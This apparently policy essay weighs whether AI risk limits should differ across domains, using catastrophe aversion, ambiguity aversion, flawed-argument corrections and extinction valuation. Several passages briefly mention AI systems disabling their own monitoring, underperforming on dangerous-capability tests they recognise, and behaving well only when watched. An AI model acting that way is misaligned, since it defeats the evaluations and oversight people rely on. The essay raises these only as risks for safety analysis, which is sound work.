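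In *What is the value of preventing a fatality?*, the philosopher Jonathan Wolff imagines a new kind of nuclear power that is as likely as an asteroid to kill 1.5 billion people. He thinks people would be less willing to accept the nuclear risk, because nobody has to build the power stations and their profits could pay for better safety. This is a reasonable basis for treating equally likely and equally harmful risks differently, and it applies to AI, which companies also develop for gain. But it applies equally to biological misuse, cyberattack and loss of control, so it may justify stricter limits on AI than on natural hazards, but not different limits for different AI risks. The argument that people haven't consented to the risk has the same weakness.

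Responsibility is a more promising reason for a stricter limit. Wolff argues that a railway may spend more to protect a passenger than an adult trespasser because it has a greater responsibility for the passenger, even though their lives are equally valuable. Similarly, an AI developer shares responsibility for a biological attack with the attacker, but may be solely responsible if its own system escapes control. A count of deaths leaves out this difference, so a stricter limit on loss of control based on responsibility would not count the same fact twice.

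The companion study suggests that the adjustment should be small. With everything else at its starting value, a death had a weight of 1.345 if business or government was to blame and 1.295 if other individuals were, a difference of about 4%. The study wasn't about AI, and people may judge AI companies more harshly, but anyone who wants a limit ten times as strict would need much stronger evidence. They would also have to apply the same reason in other domains, such as when a developer's own AI system accidentally releases a pathogen from an automated laboratory.

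Individuals also have more control over some of these dangers than others. They can keep backups against some cyberattacks and stay at home during some pandemics, but they can do little to protect themselves if society loses control of powerful AI. If more people would die because they can't protect themselves, the harm estimate should already include those deaths. The objection to being at someone else's mercy remains, but the mixed evidence on control and choice doesn't show how much stricter it should make the limit. A developer that has already counted lost freedom as a harm of losing control of AI can't count it again as dread.

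### The public's right to decide

A democratic government may adopt a stricter limit because its citizens want one, even if experts think their fear is excessive. Citizens bear the risk and are entitled to make some choices that experts consider mistaken. This argument holds whether or not dread reveals a moral truth, but only if citizens have actually made a choice. A poll about their worries is weak evidence of that, because respondents don't have to consider what people would give up under a strict limit or which other dangers would get less attention.

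Michael Spackman, who contributed a review to the report by Chilton and colleagues, notes that people may care more about voluntariness, control and the scale of an accident when they think as citizens than when they think about their own safety. The citizen's view seems more relevant to a public limit. But the people who gave so little weight to the number of deaths were answering as citizens, so they would need a chance to see what their answers imply and change them. If fears express cultural values, as Kahan suggests, a limit that follows the most fearful group may also impose that group's values on everyone else.

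An appeal to democratic authority passes the tests only if it can loosen limits as well as tighten them. A government that tightens the biological limit because voters dread pandemics must also be willing to loosen the limit on loss of control if informed voters care less about that risk than experts do. It should decide how far apart the limits will be before it knows which companies' models would exceed them. A legislature can do this by voting on a specific limit after hearing the expected deaths and financial costs.

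An AI company has no comparable authority to act on the public's behalf. It can report public fear to lawmakers or include the harm that fear causes in its own estimates. If it cites public opinion to justify a strict limit on a risk its models don't pose, but dismisses public opinion when a strict limit would delay a release, then public opinion is not the real reason for either decision.

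## Should one huge disaster count for more than many small ones?

Suppose one danger is certain to kill 200 people, and another has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million. Each causes 200 expected deaths, so the equal-harm rule treats them alike. Sunstein, who proposed this comparison, thinks a government should deal with the rare disaster first. In his view, the harm to society from losing 200 million people would be much more than a million times the harm from losing 200.

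Catastrophe aversion means counting many deaths in one event as worse than the same number spread over many events. More exactly, Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define a catastrophe-averse person as one who prefers, of two risks with the same expected deaths, the one whose possible death toll varies less. A catastrophe-accepting person prefers the one whose toll varies more, and a neutral person has no preference. Standard cost-benefit analysis is neutral because it multiplies expected deaths by a single price per death.

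### Limits that fall faster than deaths rise

Regulators of dangerous industries often draw their limit as a line on a chart. One axis shows a number of deaths, and the other shows the highest acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills at least that many. Koessler and colleagues note that limits made of several such pairs are much more common than limits with only one. A straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales follows the formula

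highest acceptable probability × (number of deaths)^α = a constant

where α is the steepness of the line. If α is 1, every point on the line has the same product of probability and deaths, as Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, points out. That is the equal-harm rule. If α is greater than 1, the acceptable probability falls faster than deaths rise, so the limit is catastrophe averse.

The Dutch rule for nuclear plants sets α at 2. It allows a yearly probability of at most 1 in 100,000 for accidents that kill 10 people and 1 in a billion for accidents that kill 1,000.

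| Deaths in the accident | Dutch limit per year | Expected deaths allowed per year | Equal-harm limit with the same starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 | 1 in 10 million |

Expected deaths fall a hundredfold from the first row to the last, whereas an equal-harm rule would keep them constant. The Dutch rule therefore gives a death in a 1,000-death accident 100 times the weight of one in a 10-death accident.

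Other regulators use much looser lines. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), a survey by Sandia National Laboratories, recommends a line with an α of 1, which the American standard for liquefied natural gas sites already uses. The yearly probability of an accident that kills N or more people must stay below 0.001/N. For 1,000 deaths, the limit is 1 in a million, a thousand times the Dutch figure. Yet Sandia places the American criteria in the middle of the range it found across countries and industries. For 10 deaths, the American limit is only ten times the Dutch one, and the gap grows with the number of deaths because the Dutch line is steeper.

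### Why limit lines can give perverse results

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that such lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. A line sets a separate limit for each death toll, so whether an installation passes depends only on the toll at which it does worst against the limit, however safe or dangerous it is at other tolls.

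Suppose a plant can have only one kind of accident, which kills 100 people and has a yearly probability of 11 in a million. It fails under the American line, because the limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people is 10 in a million. A second plant can have accidents that kill 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 people, with yearly probabilities of 900, 90, 9 and 1 in a million. It passes, because its total probability of accidents that kill at least 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 people is exactly at the limit in each case. Yet the second plant causes 0.0037 expected deaths a year, more than three times the first plant's 0.0011, and only the second could kill 1,000 people.

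Evans and Verlander would instead minimize expected disutility. To calculate it, a regulator gives each possible accident a score for how bad it would be, multiplies that score by the accident's probability, and adds up the results. The regulator can still be catastrophe averse by making the score rise faster than the number of deaths. The objection is therefore a reason to reject limit lines, but it doesn't settle whether large accidents deserve extra weight.

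### What rail passengers and others prefer

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said the public seemed more willing to accept harm from many small accidents than from a few severe ones, even when the small ones did more harm in total. British Rail acted on a similar belief in 1994. It valued preventing a death at about £715,000 in cases such as single-death accidents on platforms, according to *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013). Where an accident could affect many people who had little control, it used £2 million, or 2.8 times as much. It based the higher figure on expert judgments about six factors, including the potential for catastrophe.

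Passengers mostly disagreed with the experts. In a London Underground study the same year, 67% of 222 participants rejected the statement that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident are worse than 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents, and 20% agreed. Participants also chose between two safety programs that would prevent equally many deaths. 46% preferred the program aimed at small accidents, while 23% preferred the one aimed at large accidents. The researchers first calculated that people valued preventing a death in a large accident 0.98 times as much as preventing one in a small accident. They later changed their averaging method, which lowered the ratio to 0.79.

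Participants gave these answers partly because they doubted that money could prevent such rare and unpredictable accidents, so the ratio may understate how bad people think large accidents are. But even after the Ladbroke Grove crash, the share of people who would put rail safety ahead of road safety because of large accidents rose only from 20% to 23%. The rail industry dropped its higher value in 2003.

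*Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety* (Covey, Robinson and colleagues, 2010) checked the result with two much larger surveys, one of 1,033 people face to face and one of 1,957 online. People valued preventing a death in a large train collision 1.18 times as much as preventing one in a single-death train accident. For a large tunnel fire, the ratio was 1.11. Neither premium was statistically significant. Even if both are real, they are much smaller than the premium in the Dutch rule, which multiplies the weight of each death by ten whenever the death toll rises tenfold.

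Studies of other dangers give similar results. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, 13 suggest catastrophe acceptance, three suggest aversion and three are mixed. One of the three that suggest aversion concerned nuclear accidents, which people also dread. Another surveyed 22 senior French officials, whose responsibility for local safety may have affected their answers.

This is good evidence against the claim that the public demands steep limit lines, but weak evidence about pandemics, because the choices were hypothetical and most put fewer than 1,000 people at risk. Wording also strongly affects such choices. When the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people, 78% of participants preferred a gamble that might save everyone to a program under which 400 would die. When they described the same program as saving 200 people,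 72% preferred it to the gamble. People's insensitivity to large death tolls, which appeared in the British study of citizens' priorities, may also have affected these answers.

### Fairness and shared fate

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that avoiding catastrophes can conflict with sharing risk fairly. Suppose one person is certain to die and another is safe, so exactly one dies. If each instead faces an independent 50% risk, which seems fairer, the expected number of deaths is still one, but there is a 25% chance that both die. Spreading independent risks more evenly while keeping expected deaths the same always makes the death toll more variable.

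People tend to choose options they consider fair. In an experiment by Keller and Sarin, 53 participants decided how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone a 10% risk of death, or cut the risk to 5% for the northern half and leave it at 15% for the southern half. All but one chose equal risks, and participants nearly always preferred the option they considered fairer.

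Shared fate can also spare people grief. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and know that one of four planes is defective. Each person's risk is the same however they split up, but flying together makes it almost certain that none of them will outlive the others and have to mourn them. The US president and vice president, by contrast, travel separately because the country needs one of them to survive.

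Neither argument gives much reason to loosen limits on large AI disasters. Keeney's result assumes that each person's risk is independent, but infections spread from person to person. A pandemic can also be very unfair if poor people are less able to avoid it. And if sparing survivors grief were decisive, a disaster that killed everyone would be better than one that left survivors, which few would accept.

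### Accidents as warnings

In 1984, Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff rejected all rules that judge an accident only by its death toll, including rules that give extra weight to large tolls. They argued that an accident's effect on society depends largely on what people learn from it about future accidents. An accident that does little direct harm can have immense consequences if it makes later accidents seem more likely or more serious.

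This is true of AI, but it doesn't justify giving large disasters extra weight. An AI system that disabled its own monitoring and harmed nobody could be a more important warning than a deadly attack that used well-known methods. Developers should respond to a warning by raising their estimated probability of harm. If they also tightened the limit because of it, they would count the warning twice.

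### Recovering from large shocks

The best argument for catastrophe aversion is that a society can absorb many small losses but may not recover from one large one. Suppose ten attacks in different years each injure 10,000 people. Hospitals can treat them all, and 10% die, for a total of 10,000 deaths. Now suppose a single attack injures 100,000 people, and hospitals can still treat only 10,000. Of those, 1,000 die, and so do half of the 90,000 untreated people, for a total of 46,000 deaths. The number of injuries is the same, but the single attack kills 4.6 times as many people. This justifies a limit 4.6 times as strict only if the harm estimate applied the usual 10% death rate to all 100,000 injuries.

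Rheinberger and Treich point out that an extreme event can destroy the institutions that normally manage risk. Courts would probably not be operating after a large asteroid impact, and the Maldives couldn't fully insure against the sinking of their islands. The loss of courts, insurance and government is hard to count, and if the harm estimate leaves it out, some extra weight for very large disasters is reasonable. That weight should start at the size where those institutions would begin to fail. The Dutch rule adds weight at much smaller sizes, for accidents that most countries can easily survive.

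### Extra weight for large AI disasters

Cyberattacks range from small frauds to the disruption of a whole country, so catastrophe aversion changes which ones matter most. The table groups the $67.9 billion a year in damage that Anterola and colleagues estimate from public access to a model like Mythos Preview. The last column shows each group's share if α were 2, which would weight each dollar of damage in proportion to the size of the attack.

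| Type of attack | Average damage per success | Harm added by AI per year | Share of total | Share if α is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skill attacks, such as phishing, email fraud and ransomware against small firms | $10,000 to $550,000 | $49.65 billion | 73% | 4% |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $4 million | $18 billion | 27% | 33% |
| Attacks on well-defended organizations and software suppliers | $50 million to $500 million | $0.24 billion | 0.3% | 42% |
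| Attacks on critical infrastructure or a whole nation | $3 billion to $10 billion | $0.01 billion | 0.01% | 21% |

With an α of 1, a developer would do the most good by preventing common fraud. With an α of 2, help with phishing would hardly matter, and help with attacks on software suppliers would matter most. The inputs are weak because Anterola and colleagues chose them to add up to a worldwide total, and they call the large share of low-skill crime a modeling choice. Even so, the table shows that a preference about the size of disasters can outweigh large differences in expected harm.

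Biological harm, by contrast, is concentrated in rare, very large events. Sophisticated biological attacks have almost never happened, and the scenarios behind company thresholds involve mass casualties. Suppose cyberattacks kill ten people a year, one at a time, while the only possible biological attack would kill a million. The equal-harm rule would limit the yearly probability of the biological attack to 1 in 100,000. An α of 2 would lower this limit to 1 in 100 billion, which amounts to counting each death in the biological attack as a million times worse than a death in a cyberattack. An α of 1.1 would make the biological limit only about four times as strict as under the equal-harm rule, and an α of 1.2 would make it about 16 times as strict.

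The formula therefore always gives an exact answer to how much stricter the limit should be, but that answer is only as well justified as the choice of α. Public preferences don't justify a particular α, but a model of how hospitals and governments fail under strain could, as long as the harm estimate doesn't already include those failures.

The extra weight must also depend on the size of the event, whatever the domain. A developer who cites catastrophe aversion to justify a strict biological limit must be equally strict about a cyberattack that could kill as many people. Anyone who wants that limit must also accept that, with a fixed safety budget, less money will go to preventing fraud and more people will be defrauded.

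It can be hard to decide what counts as one event. If criminals used a single software flaw to rob a million people in a day, the attack could be counted as one disaster or as a million small crimes. California's SB 53 counts only deaths and damage from a single incident. A million separate frauds of $10,000 each would cost $10 billion and still not meet its definition of catastrophic risk, while one attack that cost $2 billion could. This is a stronger form of catastrophe aversion than the Dutch rule, because small incidents get no weight. The single-incident rule is easier to defend as a division of labor, since police and banks already deal with ordinary fraud.

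Nuclear regulators publish their limit lines before anyone assesses a particular plant. An AI developer could likewise choose α and define what counts as a single event before testing a model. Otherwise it could count the same wave of attacks as one disaster or many, whichever kept the model within its limit.

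## Do unknown probabilities call for a stricter limit?

The equal-harm rule requires a probability for every disaster. Analysts can use thousands of past attacks to estimate how often ransomware gangs succeed, but they have no comparable record of AI takeovers. Economists call uncertainty about the probability itself "ambiguity". People are ambiguity averse if they prefer known probabilities to unknown ones with the same average. An ambiguity-averse government would set a stricter limit on a poorly understood risk than on a well-understood one with the same expected harm.

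### Ellsberg's urns

The American analyst Daniel Ellsberg made the idea famous with *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). In one example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. A player names a color, draws a ball from one of the urns, and wins $100 if the color matches. Many people don't mind which color they bet on but want to draw from the urn with the known mix.

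No set of probabilities fits these choices. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red must think red has less than a 50% chance in the other urn. If they also prefer the known urn when betting on black, they must think black has less than a 50% chance there too, but the two chances have to add up to 100%. Ellsberg argued that many reasonable people break the standard rules of rational choice in this way and don't want to follow them.

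Ellsberg's example concerns a prize, whereas an AI disaster is a loss. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve note in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?* that some studies have found that people prefer unknown probabilities to known ones when they face losses. Ellsberg's choices are therefore weak evidence that the public wants stricter limits on poorly understood dangers.

### Two rules for unknown probabilities

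In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that fits Ellsberg's choices. The decision-maker lists the probabilities that seem plausible, works out how each option would do under the worst of them, and picks the option that does best:

value of an option = its lowest expected value under any plausible probability

In the unknown urn, anywhere from 0% to 100% of the balls could be red, so a bet on either color is worth $0 in the worst case, compared with $50 for the known urn.

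Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a more gradual rule in 2005. It is one of many that economists have developed since Ellsberg, and Etner, Jeleva and Tallon (2009), in *Decision theory under uncertainty*, survey the field. The decision-maker gives each plausible probability a credence, meaning a degree of belief, and then gives extra weight to the bad ones. For a single possible disaster, a simple version is

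adjusted probability = (sum of credence × probability^θ)^(1/θ)

where θ measures how much the decision-maker dislikes ambiguity. If θ is 1, the result is the ordinary average. As θ grows, the result approaches the worst plausible probability.

Suppose a developer puts 90% credence on a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 and 10% on a risk of 1 in 100.

| Rule | Probability used | Strictness compared with averaging |
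|---|---|---|
| Average (θ = 1) | 0.0011 | 1 |
| Mild ambiguity aversion (θ = 1.5) | 0.0022 | 2.0 times |
| Moderate ambiguity aversion (θ = 2) | 0.0032 | 2.9 times |
| Strong ambiguity aversion (θ = 10) | 0.0079 | 7.3 times |
| Worst plausible probability | 0.01 | 9.2 times |

If the disaster would kill 5,000 people, the average gives about 5.5 expected deaths a year, which is within a limit of 10. The worst-case rule gives 50, which is five times the limit. To pass under the worst-case rule, the risk's average could be only about 1.1 expected deaths a year, so the limit is about nine times as strict.

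The average can never be lower than the worst probability times its credence. If a developer gives the worst probability 10% credence, the worst-case rule can't set a limit more than ten times as strict as one based on the average. With 1% credence on the 1 in 100 risk, the average falls to about 1 in 5,000, but the worst-case rule still uses 1 in 100, which makes it 50 times as strict. Ambiguity now adds more strictness even though the danger looks smaller. Someone who wants a very strict limit can always get one by adding a remote possibility to the list of plausible ones.

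The worst-case rule also applies to every option, including caution. If a model might help design vaccines, a developer who follows the rule has to consider the most deaths that withholding it could plausibly cause. Using the worst case for release and the average for withholding is a different rule, and its defenders need a separate argument.

### What averaging already covers

Uncertainty about a probability can raise the estimate of expected harm even if nobody dislikes ambiguity. In the example, a developer who used only the most likely probability, 1 in 10,000, would underestimate expected harm by a factor of 11. Using the average probability corrects this. People who hear "probably 1 in 10,000, but perhaps 1 in 100" and feel that the limit should be stricter may simply have noticed that 1 in 10,000 is too low an estimate.

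An estimate that averages over the possible probabilities already includes the possibility that the risk is 1 in 100, so tightening the limit because of that possibility counts it twice. The developer can justify a stricter limit without double counting only by defending ambiguity aversion, the view that an unknown probability averaging 0.0011 is worse than a known probability of 0.0011.

For a disaster that can happen only once, such as human extinction, an unknown probability may even be better than a known one. A known yearly risk of 0.00109 gives a 10.3% chance of disaster over a century. If the yearly risk is instead either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, with the same credences as before, the chance is only 7.2%. The century is very likely to be safe if the lower figure is right, and if the higher one is right, many of the later years add no risk because the disaster has already happened.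 People might also find out which figure is right and act on it.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

An estimate of a very small probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it. During the debate over whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could destroy the Earth, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ (*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, 2017), but the chance that somebody had made a mistake was far larger.

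Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to take such mistakes into account. An expert's figure is the probability of disaster if the expert's argument is sound, so

total probability = (risk if sound × chance it is sound) + (risk if flawed × chance it is flawed)

Suppose a report puts a risk at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 1 in 100. The total risk is then about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the report's figure. In the paper's example, the risk if the argument is flawed is 1 in 1,000, and the total risk is just over 1 in a million.

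A 1 in 1,000 chance that an argument is flawed is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Flaws are more common than retractions, because many flawed papers don't need retracting. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. An argument can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory, or in the calculations. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another used metric.

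Ord and colleagues answer the objection that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. They reply that when the stated risk is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. For the same reason, doubts about an argument should lower an estimate that is close to 100%. They also answer the objection that no argument is certain, so no risk could ever be judged acceptable. They say further independent arguments help, because all of them would have to be flawed for the estimate to lose its support.

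This matters for the largest AI disasters because a limit of 10 expected deaths a year allows only a 1 in 800 million annual chance of killing all 8 billion people. If a developer argues that the chance is 1 in a billion, but the argument has the weaknesses in the example, the chance is really about 1 in 100,000, or 80,000 expected deaths a year. Two independent arguments of the same quality would still leave the risk at about nine times the limit, and three would bring it below the limit. But real safety arguments are seldom independent. For example, if a model can tell when people are watching it, its good behavior in tests and its clean monitoring record could both be misleading.

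The same correction would barely change the estimate for a cyberattack with a stated probability of 1 in 100. Even if a flaw in the argument meant the attack was certain, the estimate would rise only from 1% to about 1.1%. Developers therefore need much stronger evidence about extinction than about ordinary cyberattacks, but this is entirely because of the harm estimate, so the limit can stay the same.

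### Is it rational to avoid ambiguity?

The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein think Ellsberg's choices are a mistake. They argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009) that anyone who calls these choices rational must also accept behavior that most economists would consider absurd, such as turning down free information.

An urn from an earlier draft of their article, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), can show how this happens. The urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone who follows the worst-case rule would rather bet on "red or yellow", which has a known chance of two-thirds, than on "black or yellow", whose chance could be as low as one-third.

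Suppose a friend draws the ball and offers to reveal, before the bet, whether it is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the choice is between red and black. There might be no red balls, so red's lowest possible chance is zero, while black's is still one-third. The bettor would then choose "black or yellow", the bet that seemed half as good at the start. A bettor who foresees this will refuse to hear the answer, and might even pay the friend not to reveal it.

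Al-Najjar and Weinstein also show that an ambiguity-averse person may let sunk costs affect a later choice. They suspect people learn to avoid unknown odds in ordinary life, where an opponent may have rigged them, and then apply the habit to experiments where nobody can rig the odds.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that refusing information reflects a trade-off that arises naturally under ambiguity. In the example, the friend's answer would lead the bettor to abandon a plan that now looks best. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that existing theories fail to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational, but thinks people facing ambiguity should aim for robust choices instead of trying to avoid ambiguity. Which choices are robust depends on the options available, so he accepts that they will sometimes look inconsistent. In their *Rejoinder* (2009),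 Al-Najjar and Weinstein grant that the standard theory doesn't explain what makes a belief reasonable.

A rule that could lead a developer to skip a free safety test is a poor basis for AI policy, even if a theorist can explain why it has that result. But the concern about rigged odds applies better to AI than to urns. Attackers choose methods that defenders have overlooked, and Anterola and colleagues warn that a model may underperform on a test of dangerous abilities if it recognizes the test. In such cases, developers should distrust reassuring evidence. They can do this by raising their estimate of the probability of harm, and they should do so as readily for hackers as for bioterrorists.

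### Margins for missing data in toxicology

Toxicologists have a simpler way to handle missing knowledge. They typically take the highest dose that did no harm to animals and divide it by 100. One factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than the animals, and the other for some people being more sensitive than others. If the highest dose that did rats no harm was 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 0.5. Regulators may divide by up to ten again if important studies are missing, such as a long-term one, which could lower the limit to 0.05.

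These uncertainty factors are crude, but regulators apply the same factor to an obscure chemical as to a notorious one with the same gap in its evidence. A company can often get a factor reduced by supplying the missing study, so it has a reason to do the research.

AI regulators could borrow the method but not the numbers, because a tenfold change in dose doesn't mean a tenfold change in expected deaths. For example, they might make the limit twice as strict for any kind of disaster that has never happened, until good evidence exists. The stricter limit would apply to engineered pandemics and loss of control, but also to a cyberattack that shut down a whole country's electricity for months.

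### How good the evidence is in each domain

Cyber estimates are the easiest to check. Anterola and colleagues say the estimate of $500 billion a year in cyber harm without AI draws on 27 earlier estimates, surveys of British businesses and American individuals, and security spending. The FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024 reporting $16.6 billion in losses, which is a lower bound on annual harm.

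Testers can also watch models attempt a whole attack. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten. Even this evidence is imprecise, since two successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. Jackson and colleagues add that existing methods for measuring cyber risk assume human attackers whose abilities change slowly. Past incidents will become a worse guide to future risk as AI agents carry out more attacks.

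For sophisticated biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues point out that nobody can observe any of the three quantities in the expected-harm formula. There have been almost no attempts, nobody has measured the success rate of a complete attack, and the death toll is hypothetical. Experts can give careful estimates, but they have no record of outcomes to check them against.

Testers can still measure parts of the process. On a test of practical virology, the best models scored about 52% by April 2026, and human experts about 22%. In Anthropic's trials, participants' written protocols scored 1.82 times as high with help from Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the twofold improvement Anthropic had set as a warning sign. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. These trials were small and Anthropic reported no margins of error, so the differences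 may be noise. They are also weak evidence of how many people would attempt an attack or succeed in a laboratory.

A catastrophic loss of control has no precedent. Jackson and colleagues contrast AI with nuclear power, where engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail and estimate how often each part breaks. Nobody can write a complete list of the ways a general-purpose system might fail in open-ended settings. Smaller incidents, such as the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, show that models sometimes get past their restrictions, but not how likely such a failure is to become permanent. Anterola and colleagues also judge that nobody can yet model the harm from automated AI research.

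### What experts forecast

Without records, forecasters have to rely on judgment. The largest recent comparison of AI risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study. In this kind of study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and took part in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030.

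The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale damage to things such as democracy or privacy. Assuming organizations and governments added no new safeguards, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks.

| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval for the average | With practical, cost-effective safeguards |
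|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |

For misaligned AI, meaning systems that act against human goals or values, safeguards lowered the average from about 17% to 9%.

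The intervals show how precisely the study measured the average, and individual experts' estimates can vary much more widely. If half of them said 2% and half said 40%, the average would be 21%. The study reports that the experts differed sharply over the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment.

The results are also of little use for comparing limits. Biological weapons and cyberattacks are in the same category, and "dangerous AI capabilities" covers misuse, misalignment and accidents. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a financial loss equal to one-fifth of the estimated yearly cost of cybercrime. Even with an accurate figure for "weapons and cyberattacks", a developer couldn't tell which of the two needs more attention.

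Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, although at least one tournament counted only disasters that killed about 800 million people or more. The choice of experts may also affect the estimates. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried, and specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

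Figures this rough can still be useful. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that contested estimates are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is itself a choice. Averaging also gives high estimates a lot of influence. Suppose one group of experts puts a risk at 20% and an equally credible group puts it at 0.2%. The average is about 10%, so the worst-case rule, which uses the 20% estimate, would make the limit only about twice as strict as averaging would.

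### Uncertainty as a reason for and against limits

Companies have used uncertainty about biological risk as a reason for caution. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for known biological weapons. OpenAI did the same for GPT-5 later that year, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached OpenAI's High level. In April 2026 Anthropic still found it hard to be confident whether a model passes its threshold.

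Ordinary averaging can justify these decisions. Suppose a model would cause 1,000 expected deaths a year if it had crossed the threshold and none if it hadn't. If the limit is 10 expected deaths a year, the developer needs safeguards unless it is at least 99% sure that the model hasn't crossed the threshold.

Poor understanding of a risk has also discouraged limits. It is part of the reason Anthropic has no cyber threshold and OpenAI has none for long-range autonomy.

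The companies could reply that these are different kinds of uncertainty. They had set a threshold for biological weapons and didn't know whether a model had crossed it, but they didn't know where to set one for cyberattacks and autonomy. This explains why setting a threshold for those risks is harder, but it doesn't justify having none, since a company can set a provisional threshold and revise it. Without a threshold for a risk, the written policy allows any amount of expected harm from it.

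### When a margin for ambiguity is justified

Most concerns about unknown probabilities, such as the chance that the risk is higher than it looks or that a safety argument is flawed, belong in the harm estimate. Using them to justify a stricter limit as well would count them twice. The only remaining reason that could justify a stricter limit is a dislike of ambiguity itself. That dislike needs a practical defense, because a death from a poorly understood risk is no worse than any other.

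The best argument for a stricter limit when probabilities are unknown is that thin evidence gives a developer with a stake in the result more room to choose a low estimate, and makes it harder for anyone to prove that estimate wrong. A safety margin that grows as the evidence gets thinner offsets the temptation to estimate low and gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests. But if outside assessors have already raised the estimate to correct for the developer's optimism, the margin would correct for it a second time.

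A margin applied consistently has to be larger where the evidence is weaker, whatever the risk. Loss of control would usually get the largest margin and common cybercrime the smallest, while a rare attack on a power grid might get as large a margin as a biological attack. People who want strict limits would have to give up the margin once good evidence arrived, even if that evidence confirmed the average estimate of the danger rather than lowering it. Companies that want lenient limits could no longer cite poor understanding as a reason to set no threshold.

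The size of the margin is harder to defend because nobody has shown which value of θ is right. Still, the limit on the worst-case rule helps to rule out extreme claims. Anyone who wants to make a limit 100 times as strict because of ambiguity alone must rely on a probability to which they give no more than 1% credence. Making it two or three times as strict requires much less pessimism. Before testing a model, the developer should publish the range of probabilities it considers plausible, its credence in each, and the evidence that would remove the margin. Otherwise it could change the range afterward to get the answer it wanted.

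## Does unlimited possible loss set loss of control apart?

Loss of control could end in human extinction, which some people regard as an unlimited loss. If they are right, no probability of extinction above zero is acceptable, and loss of control seems to need a stricter limit than any risk whose worst outcome is finite. This argument depends on whether the loss from extinction is in fact unlimited, and on whether loss of control is the only risk domain that could cause it.

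### Counting the future

Under the equal-harm rule, the highest acceptable probability is the limit on expected harm divided by the loss, so it falls toward zero as the loss grows. The table uses the same illustrative limit of 10 expected deaths a year, with several ways of valuing extinction.

| What the loss includes | Lives lost | Highest acceptable probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive now | 8 billion | 1 in 800 million |
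| Future people too, if humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century | 50 billion | 1 in 5 billion |
| Future people too, if that risk is 0.1% every century | 10 trillion | 1 in 1 trillion |
| Future people too, if humanity lasts a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| An infinite loss | Infinite | Zero |

The figure of 10¹⁶ lives comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers it conservative. He concludes that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least as much as saving 100 million people. Some philosophers reject this way of counting because they think people who never come to exist lose nothing. On that view, only the first row is relevant.

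Another philosopher, David Thorstad, accepts that future people count but points out that they may never live even if humanity avoids this disaster. Suppose every century is worth v and carries the same risk of extinction, r. Surviving this century is then worth v/r on average, because humanity would last an average of 1/r centuries. At a risk of 20%, that is five centuries, or 50 billion people if 10 billion live in each. Removing this century's risk completely is worth r × v/r = v, the value of one century, whether r is high or low.

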